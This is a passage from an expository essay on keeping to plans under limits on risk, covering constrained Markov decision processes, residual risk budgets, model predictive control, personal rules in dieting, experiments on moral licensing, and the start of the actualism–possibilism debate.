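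The forecast affects her choice if, at x, she may also decline to start, which yields nothing and involves no bad states. A naive planner starts because she expects to choose a. A sophisticated planner foresees that she would choose b, calculates a risk of 0.15, and declines. She gets nothing, although a compliant policy worth 5 on average was available. A resolute planner starts and chooses a, as does a planner who can disable b before starting.

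Whether the verdict at x or at y is right depends on what the limit is for. Imagine a firm with 1,000 such machines and a repair crew that can deal with 125 breakdowns at a time. About 500 machines enter the bad branch, which puts 100 of them out of order at any moment. The other 500 add at most 25 if they run on a, which the crew can handle, but 50 if they run on b, which is too many. This remains true for an operator at y, even though her own machine escaped the bad branch, because the crew is still busy with the machines that didn't. If there is only one machine, and its owner won't accept a frequency above 0.125 from here on, b looks sensible at y. Haviv thought that intuition favours b. Chong and colleagues quote a similar requirement from the mathematician Alexander Shapiro, that decisions should not depend on scenarios the planner already knows cannot happen.

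### Squander or save

Sticking to the original plan can also be reckless. In a second example from Chong and colleagues, a woman wants to keep her expected frequency of being broke before retirement under 0.3. She has a small probability ε of winning a lottery. If she loses, she can buy a yacht, which makes the frequency 0.4, or do without it, which makes it 0.2. If she wins, she can squander the money or save it.

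She will almost certainly lose, so she has to plan to do without the yacht. That uses up only about 0.2 of her 0.3. If f is the frequency after a win, her whole plan complies when

εf + (1 − ε) × 0.2 ≤ 0.3, or f ≤ 0.2 + 0.1/ε.

With a 1% chance of winning, the limit after a win is 10.2. Since nobody can be broke more than all of the time, this is no limit at all. The formula reaches 1 at ε = 1/8, so for any rarer win she may squander everything. (Chong and colleagues give 1/11, which is enough but stricter than necessary.)

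If she checked the limit of 0.3 afresh after winning, she could not squander the money. So a fresh check makes her more careful here but less careful in Haviv's example. The reasoning that permits the squandering is also an odd kind of self-licensing. It relies partly on the fact that a win is so unlikely that what she does after one barely affects the average, and partly on her forecast that she would have gone without the yacht if she had lost, which she never had to do.

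Other kinds of limit produce stranger plans. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) describes a planner who must keep the variance of her total cost low. Her first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. After a 10 she pays another 10, and after a 0 she can choose to pay 10 or 20. If she chooses 10, her total is either 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If she chooses 20, her total is always 20 and the variance is zero. Under any limit below 25, she must plan to waste 10 whenever the first step costs 0. She would have no reason to do this if she considered only the costs still to come.

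### Carrying forward what is left of the limit

One repair is to change the limit as the planner moves. Suppose she reaches y with probability p, and expects a frequency of g if she ends up elsewhere. If the original limit is L, the limit left for her at y is

(L − (1 − p)g) / p.

In Haviv's example, the residual limit at y is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05, so action b, with a risk of 0.1, breaks the limit there as it did at x. Chong and colleagues proved that a version of Bellman's principle still holds. Under fairly standard conditions, a policy that is best from the start remains best at every state it can reach, provided the planner uses the residual limit at that state.

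This repair requires the planner to remember more. The state y no longer determines what she may do, because two people who reached y by different routes can have different limits. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the general point that when feasibility depends on further history, the planner has to add that history to the state she plans with. She must also keep track of the probabilities of branches that did not occur. The repair does not solve the problem with the lottery, since 0.2 + 0.1/ε is itself a residual limit.

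Chow and Pavone's "risk-to-go" works in a similar way. At each step the planner gives every possible next state its own risk allowance, and the allowances, suitably averaged, must not exceed her current one. Chow and Pavone apply this to the lottery with ε = 0.1 and conclude that she should save whether she wins or loses, but by their own numbers the best plan under risk-to-go is still to squander the winnings. Squandering after a win has a risk of 1 and a reward of 50, while saving after a loss has a risk of 0.2 and a reward of 10. Doing both gives a total risk of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is under 0.3, and an average reward of 14. Saving in both cases gives an average reward of only 12, because saving after a win has a reward of 30.

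Chow and Pavone's formula for updating the allowance helps to explain this. It takes the current allowance, adds the policy's future risk at the new state, and subtracts its future risk at the old one. If she plans to save in both cases, her allowance after a win is 0.165, which rules out squandering. If she plans to squander after a win, the allowance is 1.02, which permits squandering. The allowance adjusts to fit the plan, much as the spender's forecast adjusted to fit her cap. The difference is that these allowances must still average out to 0.3 at the start, so a planner who follows them is consistent and cannot exceed the original limit in expectation, though she is not necessarily prudent.

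*Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) uses a dam to show what carrying the limit forward can achieve. The dam's manager releases water to sell electricity over twelve periods, and must have at least a 0.9 probability of finishing with the water at level 10 or higher. A common shortcut is to replace the limit with a bonus for finishing at that level or above, and maximise revenue plus bonus. With a bonus of about 62.4, she met the target in 90.3% of 10,000 simulated runs.

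But that bonus is right only for the original starting point. When Carpentier and colleagues used the same strategy from period 3 with the water at level 5, it succeeded only 83.3% of the time. They then computed a strategy that treats the required probability as part of the state. Before each inflow, the manager sets a new requirement for each amount that might arrive, perhaps 0.95 after a wet period and 0.85 after an equally likely dry one, so that the average stays at 0.9. From the same point in period 3, this strategy succeeded 90.2% of the time and earned about 88 instead of 92. The computation is harder because she has to track a second quantity and make an extra set of decisions in every period.

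Carpentier and colleagues also noticed that in some dry scenarios the manager gives up on reaching the final level and sells as much water as she can. This is the gloomy form of self-licensing, except that here the rule allows it, because one failure in ten is acceptable. Under the best policy, those failures occur where success would cost the most. Keeping track of the requirement makes little difference from the original start, where the two strategies behave almost identically.

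### Limits on every path, or only on what a choice controls

Haviv preferred a path-wise limit, which must hold with probability one on every course events might take, rather than on average. Good luck on one course then can't offset recklessness on another. The lottery winner has to keep her own frequency of being broke under 0.3, so she can't squander the money. In a variant by Chong and colleagues, the limit still allows a winner to buy a yacht she can easily afford.

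She also needs to remember less under a path-wise limit. Ross and Varadarajan's *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) proved that if any policy meets a path-wise limit on long-run average cost, there is a nearly optimal one that depends only on the current state. Their earlier *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989) found that path-wise and average limits are equivalent in some classes of problem but lead to different best policies in many others.

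Under a path-wise limit, one unlucky branch can rule out every policy. In Haviv's example, no policy meets a limit of 0.125, because half the time the planner lands in a branch where the frequency is 0.2 whatever she intends to do at y. She therefore gets no guidance about y. Haviv acknowledged this but offered no solution.

Chong and colleagues propose applying the limit only to the consequences of decisions. The choice at y doesn't affect whether the planner enters the bad branch, so they leave that branch out and apply the limit of 0.125 separately to what follows a and what follows b. Then b is permissible from both x and y, and she doesn't have to abandon her plan. But the overall frequency is 0.15, so they achieve consistency by giving up the original limit, and the repair crew with room for 125 machines would still have 150 to deal with.

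The proposal also works much better for risks that nobody could have avoided than for risks the planner chose to take. Suppose again that she could have stayed at home. The bad branch was then partly her own doing, and if she ignores it once she reaches y, a gamble she chose to take no longer counts against her.

### When the limit moves along with the planner

Many real limits cover a fixed period ahead, such as the next ten days or the next year. Cohen and Elliott (2009), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, cite the Basel II banking rules. For market risk, regulators calculated a ten-day figure at the 99% level, roughly the loss a bank should exceed in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. The window moves forward by one day each day, so tomorrow's check covers a date that today's leaves out.

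This can make a large difference in the four-week budget. Suppose the cap of 400 applies to the coming four weeks instead of one particular month, and the spender checks it afresh every week. She spends 160 now and forecasts 80 for each of the next three weeks, then does the same the following week. She passes every time and spends 640 in every four weeks, without ever having to lower her forecast. Under the fixed cap she failed the can test in week 4, but now she always passes it, because she could always spend nothing in the weeks ahead.

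Cohen and Elliott show that investors who plan naively within a moving window will not in general keep to their plans. Sophistication does not easily solve this, because to predict tomorrow's choice an investor has to look as far as tomorrow's window extends, then as far as the next day's, and so on, until she is planning for the distant future and the window no longer matters. Cohen and Elliott settle for a weaker property, dependability, which allows the investor to change her plan only in ways she would have welcomed at the outset had she been able to consider them. They prove that a simple investment problem has this property under certain assumptions about the available policies. A fixed end date is a more direct solution where one makes sense. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, adopt a fixed lifetime because it avoids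 the inconsistency that a sliding horizon of fixed length causes.

### A rover that drives over the rocks

Planners that cannot see their current state face a sharper version of Haviv's problem. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must cross a cave through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks causes wheel damage of 10. The expected damage must not exceed 5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time.

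Suppose the sensor reports rocks. The probability of rocks rises to 0.8 and the expected damage in tunnel A rises to 8, well over the limit. Under the best policy by the usual standard, the rover drives in anyway, because that standard applies the limit to the expected damage before the reading. At that point a good report was equally likely and would have lowered the expected damage to 2, so the average was 5, which is within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". It resembles the lottery winner's spree, but it happens half the time.

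They require the policy to pass a check after every sequence of actions and observations that it can lead to. Leaving discounting aside, the damage so far plus the expected damage still to come must not exceed the original limit. This is the spender's check, S + x + F ≤ 400, except that she could pick any F, whereas here F must be the expected damage still to come under a specific policy, and that policy must pass the same check at each later point. After a report of rocks, the rover has taken no damage yet, so its remaining limit is still 5 and the check rules out tunnel A, at 8.

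The table gives Ho and colleagues' results for three ways of planning. The first planner computes a policy under the usual limit and keeps to it, the second recomputes it at every step, and the third uses the recursive check. Each cell shows the average reward and, in brackets, how often the planner overran the remaining budget.

| Problem | Keeps the first policy | Plans again at every step | Recursive check |
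|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tunnel cave, simplified | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger behind a door | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, small | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, medium | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, large | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
| Larger tunnel problem | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

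In the simplified cave, the planner that replans at every step is naive in the economists' sense. It heads for tunnel A because its current policy is worth 12, then switches when the sensor reports rocks and ends up with about 6. If it had foreseen the switch, it would have chosen a different first step and received 10. Replanning also did not reliably make the rover safer. In the small rock-sampling problem, it raised the rate of overruns from 51% to 78%.

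The first column makes its policies look worse than they are, because the figures in brackets measure a standard they were not designed to meet. These policies mostly kept their average cost close to the limit. The recursive check also has drawbacks. It reduced the reward by about 40% in the large rock-sampling problem, and the algorithm of Ho and colleagues is not guaranteed to finish. The recursive check would not help in Haviv's example, because the bad branch exceeds the limit whatever the planner does.

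In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) study a related rule for planners who do see the state. After any history that can occur, the expected cost of the continuation must stay within a bound that depends on the current state. The planner therefore gets a fresh limit at every state, as at y in Haviv's example, but takes all of these limits into account before her first step. Gan and Mandal proved that policies which look only at the current state can be worse than the best available policy, and that finding even a roughly optimal policy of this kind is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Memory, which residual limits also require, makes the computation easier here. If the planner may use the whole history, a fast algorithm gets as close to the best reward as she likes while exceeding each bound by no more than a small amount that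 she sets.

### Keeping a safe plan in reserve

Engineers who control vehicles and chemical plants can deal with later choices through model predictive control, in which a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. The computer may take a step that looks fine but later leaves no acceptable plan. A controller is recursively feasible if having an acceptable plan at one step guarantees that it will have one at the next.

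The standard way to ensure this is to take a step only if a complete safe plan exists for afterwards, ending in a condition the system can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still. Suppose a cart can change its speed by at most 1 metre per step from one step to the next. It is moving at 3 metres per step, and a wall is 8 metres ahead. If it speeds up to 4, it will have 4 metres left after that step, but slowing down through 3, 2 and 1 takes 6 metres. A controller that checks only one step ahead would accept speeding up, because the cart doesn't hit the wall during that step. It would find the next step acceptable too, but at the step after that it couldn't avoid the wall.

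A controller with a safe plan in reserve keeps the speed at 3 instead. That leaves 5 metres, and braking through speeds 2 and 1 takes only 3 metres. At the next step, the controller looks for a better option than braking. If it finds none or runs out of time, it carries out the next part of the braking plan. This is sure to be available because it is the rest of the plan the controller checked a step earlier.

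The spender's budget shows why it matters that the controller actually brakes. Suppose again that she can't avoid spending 40 a week on food. After two weeks at 160, she would finish at exactly 400 if she followed a reserve plan of buying only food. In week 3 she wants to spend 80, but that would leave nothing for food in week 4. If she merely expects herself to follow the reserve plan, she spends the 80 anyway and finishes at 480, as before. If her bank enforces the plan by releasing only 40 a week from then on, she finishes at 400.

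Both arrangements let her spend 160 in each of the first two weeks. But the bank's block is a precommitment, so the plan depends on a forecast of what the bank will do rather than what she will do. If she can get the block lifted with a phone call, she has to predict her own choices again. Enforcing the plan also doesn't make it a good one. Two lavish weeks followed by two bleak ones may be a poor way to spend 400, and a spender who foresaw the block might well have divided the money more evenly.

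Some learning systems have a similar safeguard built in. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) assumes that an agent can always do nothing at no cost, and removes every action that the remaining budget won't cover. The agent then cannot exceed its budget, whatever it has learned to prefer. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), a running budget also restricts the available actions, and an agent that starts in a state where the restrictions can be met will stay in such states and keep the original limit on expected cost. Doing nothing keeps an agent within its budget, but it isn't always safe. The first paper notes that collisions and dangerously low blood sugar depend on what happens after an action, so a budget check alone does not prevent them.

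Random disturbances weaken the guarantee, since no braking plan is certain to work if a gust of wind can be arbitrarily strong. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) sets a required probability of staying safe for a whole mission and shows that recursive feasibility then holds in expected value, which is weaker than a guarantee on every path. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) lets a controller that can no longer meet its limits relax them by the smallest amount that makes a plan possible.

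The second approach suits the spender who has already used 320 and knows that she will spend 80 in week 4 whatever happens. She needs 40 for food in week 3, so she can't finish below 440. A rule of smallest relaxation raises her cap only to 440, so she still can't buy the coat.

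## The dieter who sees today's choice as one of a series

A spender whose bank releases only 40 a week doesn't have to trust herself, but most diets have no such outside limit. A dieter who has resolved to eat no cake can walk into a bakery whenever she likes, yet some people keep such resolutions for years. The psychiatrist George Ainslie calls these resolutions personal rules. In his account, the dieter treats today's choice as evidence about her later ones. If she eats cake today, she will expect to eat it next time too, so she stands to lose more than one day's dieting.

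Many people run their finances this way. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) cites a survey of customers of an American pension provider in which 37% set themselves a detailed spending budget. Nobody enforces these budgets, but 45% of the people who set one thought their spending would rise a great deal without it.

### One cake or three

Ainslie assumes that people discount the future along a curve that is steep at first and then flattens out. A simple version is

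value = amount / (1 + delay in days).

Suppose a canteen serves cake every five days. Eating the cake is worth 5 to the dieter immediately, and skipping it is worth 9 the next day. When the cake is in front of her, she values skipping it at 9/2 = 4.5, which is less than 5, so she eats it. Five days earlier, she would have valued eating it at 5/6 = 0.83 and skipping it at 9/7 = 1.29, so she would have planned to skip it.

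Now suppose that whatever she does today also settles the next two servings:

- Eating three times: 5 + 5/6 + 5/11 = 6.29
- Skipping three times: 9/2 + 9/7 + 9/12 = 6.54

Skipping has the higher total. Researchers call evaluating the choices together like this bundling. With only two servings, eating would still have won, 5.83 to 5.79. Bundling also depends on the shape of the discount curve. It doesn't help under exponential discounting, because each later pair of values is a scaled-down copy of today's pair, so if cake wins today it also wins in the total. Bundling can work in the β-δ model because the model discounts both options in each later pair by β.

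Her decision therefore depends on what she expects to do at the next two servings.

| What she expects at the next two servings | Value of eating today | Value of skipping today | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as she does today | 6.29 | 6.54 | skip |
| To skip, whatever she does today | 7.04 | 6.54 | eat |
| To eat, whatever she does today | 6.29 | 5.79 | eat |

Whether she is sure she will skip later or sure she will eat later, she adds the same amount to both sides, and 5 still beats 4.5. The same calculation therefore produces both the hopeful and the gloomy kinds of self-licensing, and becoming more optimistic about herself does not make a dieter more restrained. She holds back only if she thinks her later choices are correlated with today's.

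She doesn't have to be certain of this. Skipping the two later cakes is worth 0.75 to her today, and she needs 0.5 to make up for missing the cake in front of her. Skipping today's cake is therefore better for her if she believes it raises her chance of skipping the later ones by more than about 67 percentage points. If she looks ten servings ahead instead of three, 30 points are enough.

### Why a lapse lowers the forecast

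In *Recursive Self-Prediction*, Ainslie compares the dieter's series of choices to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player would gain by cheating in any single round but both do better if they keep cooperating. The players here are her successive selves, and each choice is a test case for whether the others will cooperate. So it can make sense for her to act as though one choice settled three, even though eating cake on Monday doesn't force her to eat it on Saturday.

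If the dieter eats on Monday, she remembers it on Saturday, expects to go on eating, and sees no point in holding out. If she skips on Monday, she still trusts the rule on Saturday and has a reason to skip again. So a dieter who trusts herself and one who has given up may both be predicting their own choices correctly.

A dieter who follows Ainslie's kind of rule has to base her forecasts on her past choices, so she can't just replace a missed forecast with a new one, as the spender could. Ainslie wrote in 1992 that a person's best information about future choices is "his knowledge of his past behavior under similar circumstances".

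A sophisticated dieter who reasons backward, like the worker with the report, could never keep the rule in a series with a known end. If the canteen will close after three servings, she will eat the last cake, because no later choice depends on it. She knows that skipping the second cake won't change this, so she will eat that one too. The same reasoning leads her to eat today's.

An endless series has no last serving from which to reason backward. But Bénabou and Tirole point out that such a series supports an unlimited number of patterns of behavior, and that a person can renegotiate with herself after a lapse. On Saturday, the dieter may decide that Monday's cake doesn't count and that the diet starts now. If she foresees this on Monday, she has little to fear from eating the cake.

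### "Just this once"

When the dieter makes an exception, she tries to take today's cake out of the series. If the exception doesn't affect her later choices, she is right to eat the cake, because she gets 7.04 instead of 6.54. But she may have an equally good excuse on Saturday. If she finds one at all three servings, she gets 6.29, less than if she had kept the rule.

A birthday is a fairly safe exception because it comes once a year and she can't move it. A hard day at work is much less safe because it can happen at any time, and she decides whether today was hard while she is looking at the cake. This is one reason to prefer "no cake except on my birthday" to "not too much cake". Under the vaguer rule she might never notice a lapse, and unnoticed lapses can't lower her forecast.

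### A reputation with oneself

Ainslie says less about why one lapse should predict another. Bénabou and Tirole give a reason in a model where the dieter doesn't know how strong her will is. She finds out during a craving but later can't recall how the craving felt. She may still remember what she did, and she judges the strength of her will by that.

The model has two days. Each morning, the dieter either gives in straight away or tries to diet. If she tries, a craving comes in the afternoon, and she either perseveres or gives up. Suppose that:

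- not trying gives her 2 immediately,
- trying and then giving up gives her 3 later,
- persevering gives her 7.5 later, at an immediate cost of 2 in craving.

In the morning, immediate pleasure counts double, so she values not trying at 4. In the afternoon, the craving counts as 4 if her will is strong (β = 0.5) and 5 if it is weak (β = 0.4). Her later benefit is 4.5 higher if she perseveres than if she gives up, so on the last day a strong-willed dieter perseveres and a weak-willed one gives up.

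On the second morning she doesn't know which she is. Trying is worth 7.5 − 2 = 5.5 if she is strong and 3 if she is weak. If p is the probability she gives to being strong, she tries when

5.5p + 3(1 − p) ≥ 4, or p ≥ 0.4.

During the craving on the first afternoon, a weak-willed dieter knows that she is weak, and giving up would leave her better off by 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. But if she remembers the lapse tomorrow, she will conclude that she is weak and won't try, which will give her 2 instead of 3. If she remembers lapses with probability λ, giving up reduces her expected payoff tomorrow by λ × 1. So she perseveres when λ is above one half, provided that she began with p of at least 0.4. She does this to preserve tomorrow morning's forecast, even though she knows it is too hopeful.

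This solves the problem of the known end, because she restrains herself on the first day even though she will give in on the second. It also explains why self-confidence matters. Bénabou and Tirole show that as p falls below the threshold, a weak-willed dieter becomes less likely to persevere, and with low enough confidence she doesn't try at all. Outside control can make this worse. If strict parents prevent her from eating cake on the first day, she learns nothing about her will from abstaining. A commitment device has the same drawback for someone who will one day have to manage without it.

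In the model, the dieter can make excuses when cravings vary in strength, because a lapse could mean either that she was weak or that the craving was unusually strong. If she readily blames the craving, the lapse barely lowers her confidence in her willpower, and the rule no longer restrains her. If she can't check the excuse afterwards, she may refuse even sensible exceptions, because she is afraid she would later see them as signs of weakness. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain miserliness, workaholism and anorexia. They find such over-rigid rules more likely when confidence is low and excuses are hard to verify.

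An experiment by Kivetz and Simonson (2002) suggests that some people know their rules are too strict. About a quarter of participants chose a treat, such as a massage or fancy wine, over a cash prize of equal or greater value. They said they would have spent the cash on something like rent. When participants were offered grocery credit instead of a treat, 92% took the cash.

Bénabou and Tirole acknowledged that no study had directly tested whether self-reputation gives personal rules their force. Their model also assumes that the dieter cannot later recall how strong her craving felt or how hard it was to resist. If she could, remembering whether she ate the cake would teach her nothing more about her will.

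### Linked choices and patience

Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001) that came close to testing this. Kirby and Guastello used auctions to find two sums of money for each participant, such that the participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum when both were delayed by another ten days. They then told participants that they would face the immediate choice again after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and could choose freely each time. After hearing this, 33% switched to the larger sum.

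Another condition added the suggestion that today's choice was the best indication of how the participant would choose every time. In that condition, 46% switched, though the difference from 33% was not statistically significant. When a single choice settled all five occasions, 84% switched.

The last figure supports the arithmetic of bundling. Ainslie and John Monterosso found something similar in 2003 with eight rats, which chose a larger, delayed drink of sugar water more often when each choice brought three drinks in succession. Rats presumably don't make resolutions, so bundling can work without a personal rule. The 33% is more relevant to dieters, because those participants remained free to choose differently later. But all the participants had started out preferring the smaller immediate sum, so anyone who switched at random would have been counted as choosing patiently.

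### A series that encourages indulgence

Khan and Dhar found the opposite. Besides the magazine predictions, they ran several experiments in which some participants chose once between a tempting option and a more worthwhile one, while others knew they would face the same choice again in a week or a month. In every experiment, knowing about the later choice made people more likely to take the tempting option now.

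The table gives the share who took it. The last column is φ, a measure of association that is 0 when two yes-or-no facts are unrelated and 1 when they always go together.

| Choice | People compared | Single choice | One of two choices | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowbrow or highbrow film | 80 | 57.5% | 80% | 0.24 |
| Lowbrow or highbrow magazine | 60 | 53% | 83% | 0.32 |
| Cookie or plain yogurt | 60 | 57% | 83% | 0.29 |
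| Cookie or plain yogurt, second experiment | 80 | 47.5% | 70% | 0.23 |
| 100 rupees now or 175 in two weeks | 132 | 37% | 64.5% | 0.27 |
| Cookie or plain yogurt, third experiment | 60 | 47% | 90% | 0.47 |

Khan and Dhar attribute this to guilt. In the first cookie experiment, women who expected to face the same choice again the next week thought they would feel less guilty about the cookie (3.2 on a seven-point scale, against 4.6 for those with a single choice). A wish for variety explains the results less well. Someone who wants one magazine of each kind should pick a highbrow one the week after a lowbrow one, but in week 2 the women who had known about both choices took lowbrow magazines slightly more often than the others, 53% against 40%.

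In the experiment with rupees, the effect appeared only among people who scored high on a questionnaire about self-control. The share of them who chose the smaller, immediate sum rose from 21% to 64%. Among those who scored low, the share was high in both conditions, at 70% and 65%. Perhaps only people with a record of restraint can believe a forecast that they will show restraint next time.

These experiments were small. In the film experiment and the first two cookie experiments, the difference would have lost statistical significance at the 5% level if one participant in the series group had chosen differently. The agreement among six comparisons is more persuasive than any one of them.

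### Expecting to do a good deed

Khan and Dhar's participants expected to make a better choice of the same kind, while those in Cascio and Plant's *Prospective moral licensing* expected to do a good deed unrelated to the act that followed. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) lists the sizes of the four effects that Cascio and Plant found. The sizes are given in Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary.

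| Study | Expected deed | What participants did next | People compared | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skip a meal for a Red Cross fundraiser | Judged a Black and a White job candidate | 86 | 0.54 |
| 2 | The same | The same | 51 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Give blood | Rated openly racist statements | 54 | 1.26 |
| 4 | Skip a meal for a Red Cross fundraiser | Rated stereotypes of Black people | 74 | 0.60 |

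In each study, those who expected to do the good deed showed more racial bias. Cascio and Plant took the third study as evidence for their idea of moral credits. Someone with a good record may be able to present an ambiguous decision as unprejudiced, but an openly racist statement is hard to present that way.

The third study also has a serious weakness. According to Pacific Standard, it had 94 students, and the group expecting to do good was the 25 who said yes when asked if they would give blood. Cascio and Plant compared them with 29 students who had answered a question with no moral content and 27 who had answered none. That leaves 13 students, presumably those who said no. If they were left out for that reason, the groups were no longer random, and students who readily agree to a request may also readily agree with statements on a questionnaire.

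The four comparisons include 265 people in total. A single study with two groups would need about 330 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, the average Blanken and colleagues found for moral licensing in general. Their list also includes two unpublished studies in which participants said whether they planned to donate their organs after death. Neither showed clear licensing (d = 0.05 with 38 people and −0.34 with 61; negative means better behavior). In a published study of 97 people by Brown and colleagues (2011), those who first rated how well they would behave in imagined dilemmas cheated more on a maths task than those who didn't (d = 0.41).

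Khan and Dhar's results also make it puzzling that a promise to give blood should license prejudice, since an unrelated future choice had little effect in their study. When they told women choosing a snack that next week's choice would be between films, 63% took the cookie, compared with 57% of women who had only one choice to make. With 30 women in each group, they could have missed a moderate effect. The difference between the studies may also matter, because Cascio and Plant's participants had agreed to do something good, while the women had only learned that they would have another choice.

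### The record for past good deeds

Researchers have tested licensing by past deeds much more often than licensing by planned ones. Licensing by a past deed doesn't depend on a forecast, because the deed is already done. But someone who plans to give blood next week can feel licensed by the plan and then not give blood.

Early summaries of this research found a modest effect. Blanken and colleagues combined 91 comparisons with 7,397 participants and got a d of 0.31. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral licensing*, got nearly the same from 106 effects. Because Blanken and colleagues counted good intentions along with good deeds, their average covers Cascio and Plant's studies too. Blanken and colleagues also noticed that published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected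 for this in two ways and got estimates of 0.18 and −0.05.

Direct replications have given weaker support for licensing. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, drew a random sample of studies that they could run online and repeated each with 2.5 times as many participants. Of 25 findings, 73% had originally shown licensing. In the replications, only 8% did, while 20% showed good behavior leading to more good behavior and 72% showed no clear effect. Martuza (2024), in *Essays in Moral Decisions*, reports a replication with Olivia Kim that had 5,091 participants. Those who recalled a good deed were more willing to help others than those who recalled something neutral.

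The moral licensing effect may exist under narrower conditions. Ferguson (2024) found it reliable only when researchers measured whether people went on to do something bad (an effect of 0.25), rather than whether they did less of something good. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and divided them by whether anyone was watching. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when participants were observed and −0.01 when they were not. This difference would explain why online replications fail. It also suggests that people use good deeds mainly to protect their standing with others, which would matter little to a dieter eating alone.

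This evidence does not directly refute Khan and Dhar. Blanken and colleagues left out studies of self-control because eating a cookie is not a moral offence, and most of the replications concern deeds people had done or recalled. But Khan and Dhar's experiments are about as small as the ones that failed to replicate, so their exact percentages deserve little trust.

### Do later choices seem to depend on today's?

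To find out why their results differed from Kirby and Guastello's, Khan and Dhar added a condition to their third cookie experiment. They told participants in this condition that today's choice was the best indicator of next week's, because the situation would be the same. The share choosing the cookie fell from 90% to 53%. This fits the canteen example, in which seeing today's choice as one of a series gives the dieter an excuse to eat the cake if she expects to be good later anyway, but not if she expects to repeat today's choice.

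Even so, the suggestion removed the licence without making people more restrained than they were with a single choice, about 47%. One possible reason is that the series was too short. In the canteen example, skipping became worthwhile when three servings were linked, but not when two were. Khan and Dhar offered two choices, while Kirby and Guastello offered five.

The second cookie experiment shows that dependence can't fully explain the choices. Khan and Dhar told some women that they would receive a yogurt next week and others that they would receive a cookie, so today's choice could not affect next week's snack in either group. The later snack therefore cancels out in the canteen arithmetic, and both groups should choose alike. But 90% of the women expecting a yogurt chose a cookie now, against 42.5% of those expecting a cookie. The women seem to have kept a total, as the spender did with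 her cap of 400, and to have felt that one cookie in two weeks was acceptable but two were not.

It is also unclear whether people who see a link between their choices are right. The magazine experiment gives a little evidence, because Khan and Dhar recorded what the same women chose in both weeks. Their percentages imply that, among the 30 who knew about both choices, 15 of the 25 who took a lowbrow magazine in week 1 took a lowbrow one in week 2, compared with 1 of the 5 who began with a highbrow one. The difference of 40 percentage points is in the direction that Ainslie's account requires, but only five women began with a highbrow magazine, and differences in taste could produce the gap without any effect of the first choice on the second. The pattern reversed among the 30 who didn't know about the second choice, where 4 of the 16 who began with a lowbrow magazine took a lowbrow one in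 week 2, compared with 8 of the 14 who began with a highbrow one.

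## Professor Procrastinate: does expected failure change what one ought to do?

The dieter's lapses harm only herself, but when an agent's lapses would harm someone else, there is also a moral question: if she would fail later, does that change what she ought to do now? Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly using a case that Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) published in 1978.

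A graduate student with an upcoming job talk asks Professor Procrastinate to review his paper. If she agrees and reviews it, he will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, he will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and receive a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't review it, he will get no offer. Nothing prevents her from reviewing the paper, but if she agreed, she would freely choose not to.

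The disagreement is sharper when more is at stake. Suppose the paper is a plan for giving a new drug to patients, and one of the doses is fatally high. If the professor reviewed the plan, she would catch the mistake and improve the rest. If she declined, a colleague would catch the mistake but make no other improvements. If she agreed and did nothing, nobody would check the plan and patients would die. The numbers in the table show roughly how good or bad each outcome is.

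| What she does | Job talk | Drug plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees and reviews | first-rate offer (10) | safe and improved (10) |
| Declines | second-rate offer (0) | safe (0) |
| Agrees and doesn't review | no offer (−10) | patients die (−10,000) |

Philosophers usually assume there is a definite fact about what she would do, and they ask what she ought to do given all the facts, whether or not she knows them. So she can't pick a forecast that suits her, the way the spender did when budgeting. The question is what she may or must do given an accurate forecast.

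### What she could do and what she would do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) defines the two main views roughly as follows:

- **Possibilism:** an agent ought to do something if and only if she can do it and it is part of the best series of acts she can perform from then until the end of her life.
- **Actualism:** an agent ought to do something if and only if she can do it and what would happen if she did it is better than what would happen if she did anything else at that time.

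A possibilist compares all three rows of the table. The best is to agree and review, and agreeing is part of it, so the possibilist concludes that the professor ought to agree. An actualist compares only the two answers the professor can give today and judges each by what would happen if she gave it. Agreeing would lead to −10,000 and declining to 0, so the actualist concludes that she ought to decline.

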